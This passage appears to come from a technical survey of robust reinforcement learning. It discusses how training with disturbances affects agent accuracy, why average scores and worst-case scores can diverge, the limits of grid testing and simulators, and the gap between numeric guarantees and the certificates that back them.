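Across 21 models, observation disturbances lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, reward disturbances by about 40 and transition disturbances by about 30. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

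Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on problems with the first three kinds of disturbance, otherwise following an existing training recipe. The accuracy lost to transition disturbances fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although training included none of them. The accuracy lost to action disturbances, which training did include, stayed at about 14 points.

The model's mistakes suggest why the training helped with errors it had never seen. After an error, the original model often stopped trying and answered in text. This happened in 380 of the failed cases with the original model and about 240 with the new one. Wrong tool calls rose from 428 to about 460, so the new model kept trying more often but did not always choose the right call.

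A further experiment used only observation and action disturbances in training and tested on reward disturbances. Accuracy rose from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. A training set of the same size that also included reward disturbances raised it to 30.3 percent, so training without them gave a little over a third of that gain. The theorems on domain randomization don't predict any such benefit either. As with ATLA-SA's resistance to disturbed actions, the benefit seems to come from learning to recover from mistakes in general.

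### Averages, minima and guarantees

Chen and colleagues define robust reinforcement learning by the worst case over a set, but their score is an average over a fixed list, and the two can rank policies differently. In the earlier example of the ten floors, the fast gait has the better average even though it does very badly on one floor, while a worst-case planner can choose the careful gait.

Taking the lowest score instead of the average would not fully solve the problem. The main tests on Hopper change gravity, body shape and motor strength one at a time. If a designer's uncertainty set allows each to vary by 40 percent, the worst case may be a combination of all three, which these tests do not include. The drop under combined shifts suggests that these combinations can matter a great deal.

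RRLS tries combinations of parameters, but it can still miss the worst one. Suppose a policy fails only when each of three parameters falls within a particular twentieth of its range. A grid with ten values per parameter has 1,000 combinations, but it would miss a randomly placed failure region of this size more than nine times in ten. Running too few episodes can also hide failures. A robot that falls in one episode out of ten has about a 12 percent chance of showing no falls in 20 episodes.

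These tests also run in simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can exploit a simulator's errors, and a test that changes a few parameters of the same simulator can leave those errors in place.

A test can refute a guarantee only if the guarantee includes a number. For the robot at the polished floor, robust planning guarantees an expected return of at least 6.3 from crossing if the probability of falling is at most 0.3. If the robot reliably averaged less than that on a floor where it falls 25% of the time, the model or the code would have to contain a mistake. An average of 6.75, which the model predicts for that floor, is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it, because the robot hasn't crossed the worst floor the guarantee covers, where it would fall 30% of the time.

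The neural network methods in these benchmarks have no usable number of this kind. RFQI's bound contains a coverage constant that nobody can calculate for a walking robot, and the bound behind ATLA-SA's penalty usually exceeds the largest possible loss, so no benchmark score could contradict either bound. A score can still show that training fell short, because a policy can't be optimal for a set if another policy has a higher worst-case return over it. Such a result would be evidence against convergence, but not against a theorem about the objective.

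Trained adversaries are better than a fixed list for finding the worst case, because they search for each policy's own weaknesses. Even the strongest attack found gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return. A lower limit requires a *certificate*, a calculation that covers every allowed disturbance at once. Zhang and colleagues calculate certificates by bounding a network's output over all the false observations in $B(s)$. One of their agents for the video game Pong had a perfect score of 21 under attack, although the calculation could certify practically none of its actions.
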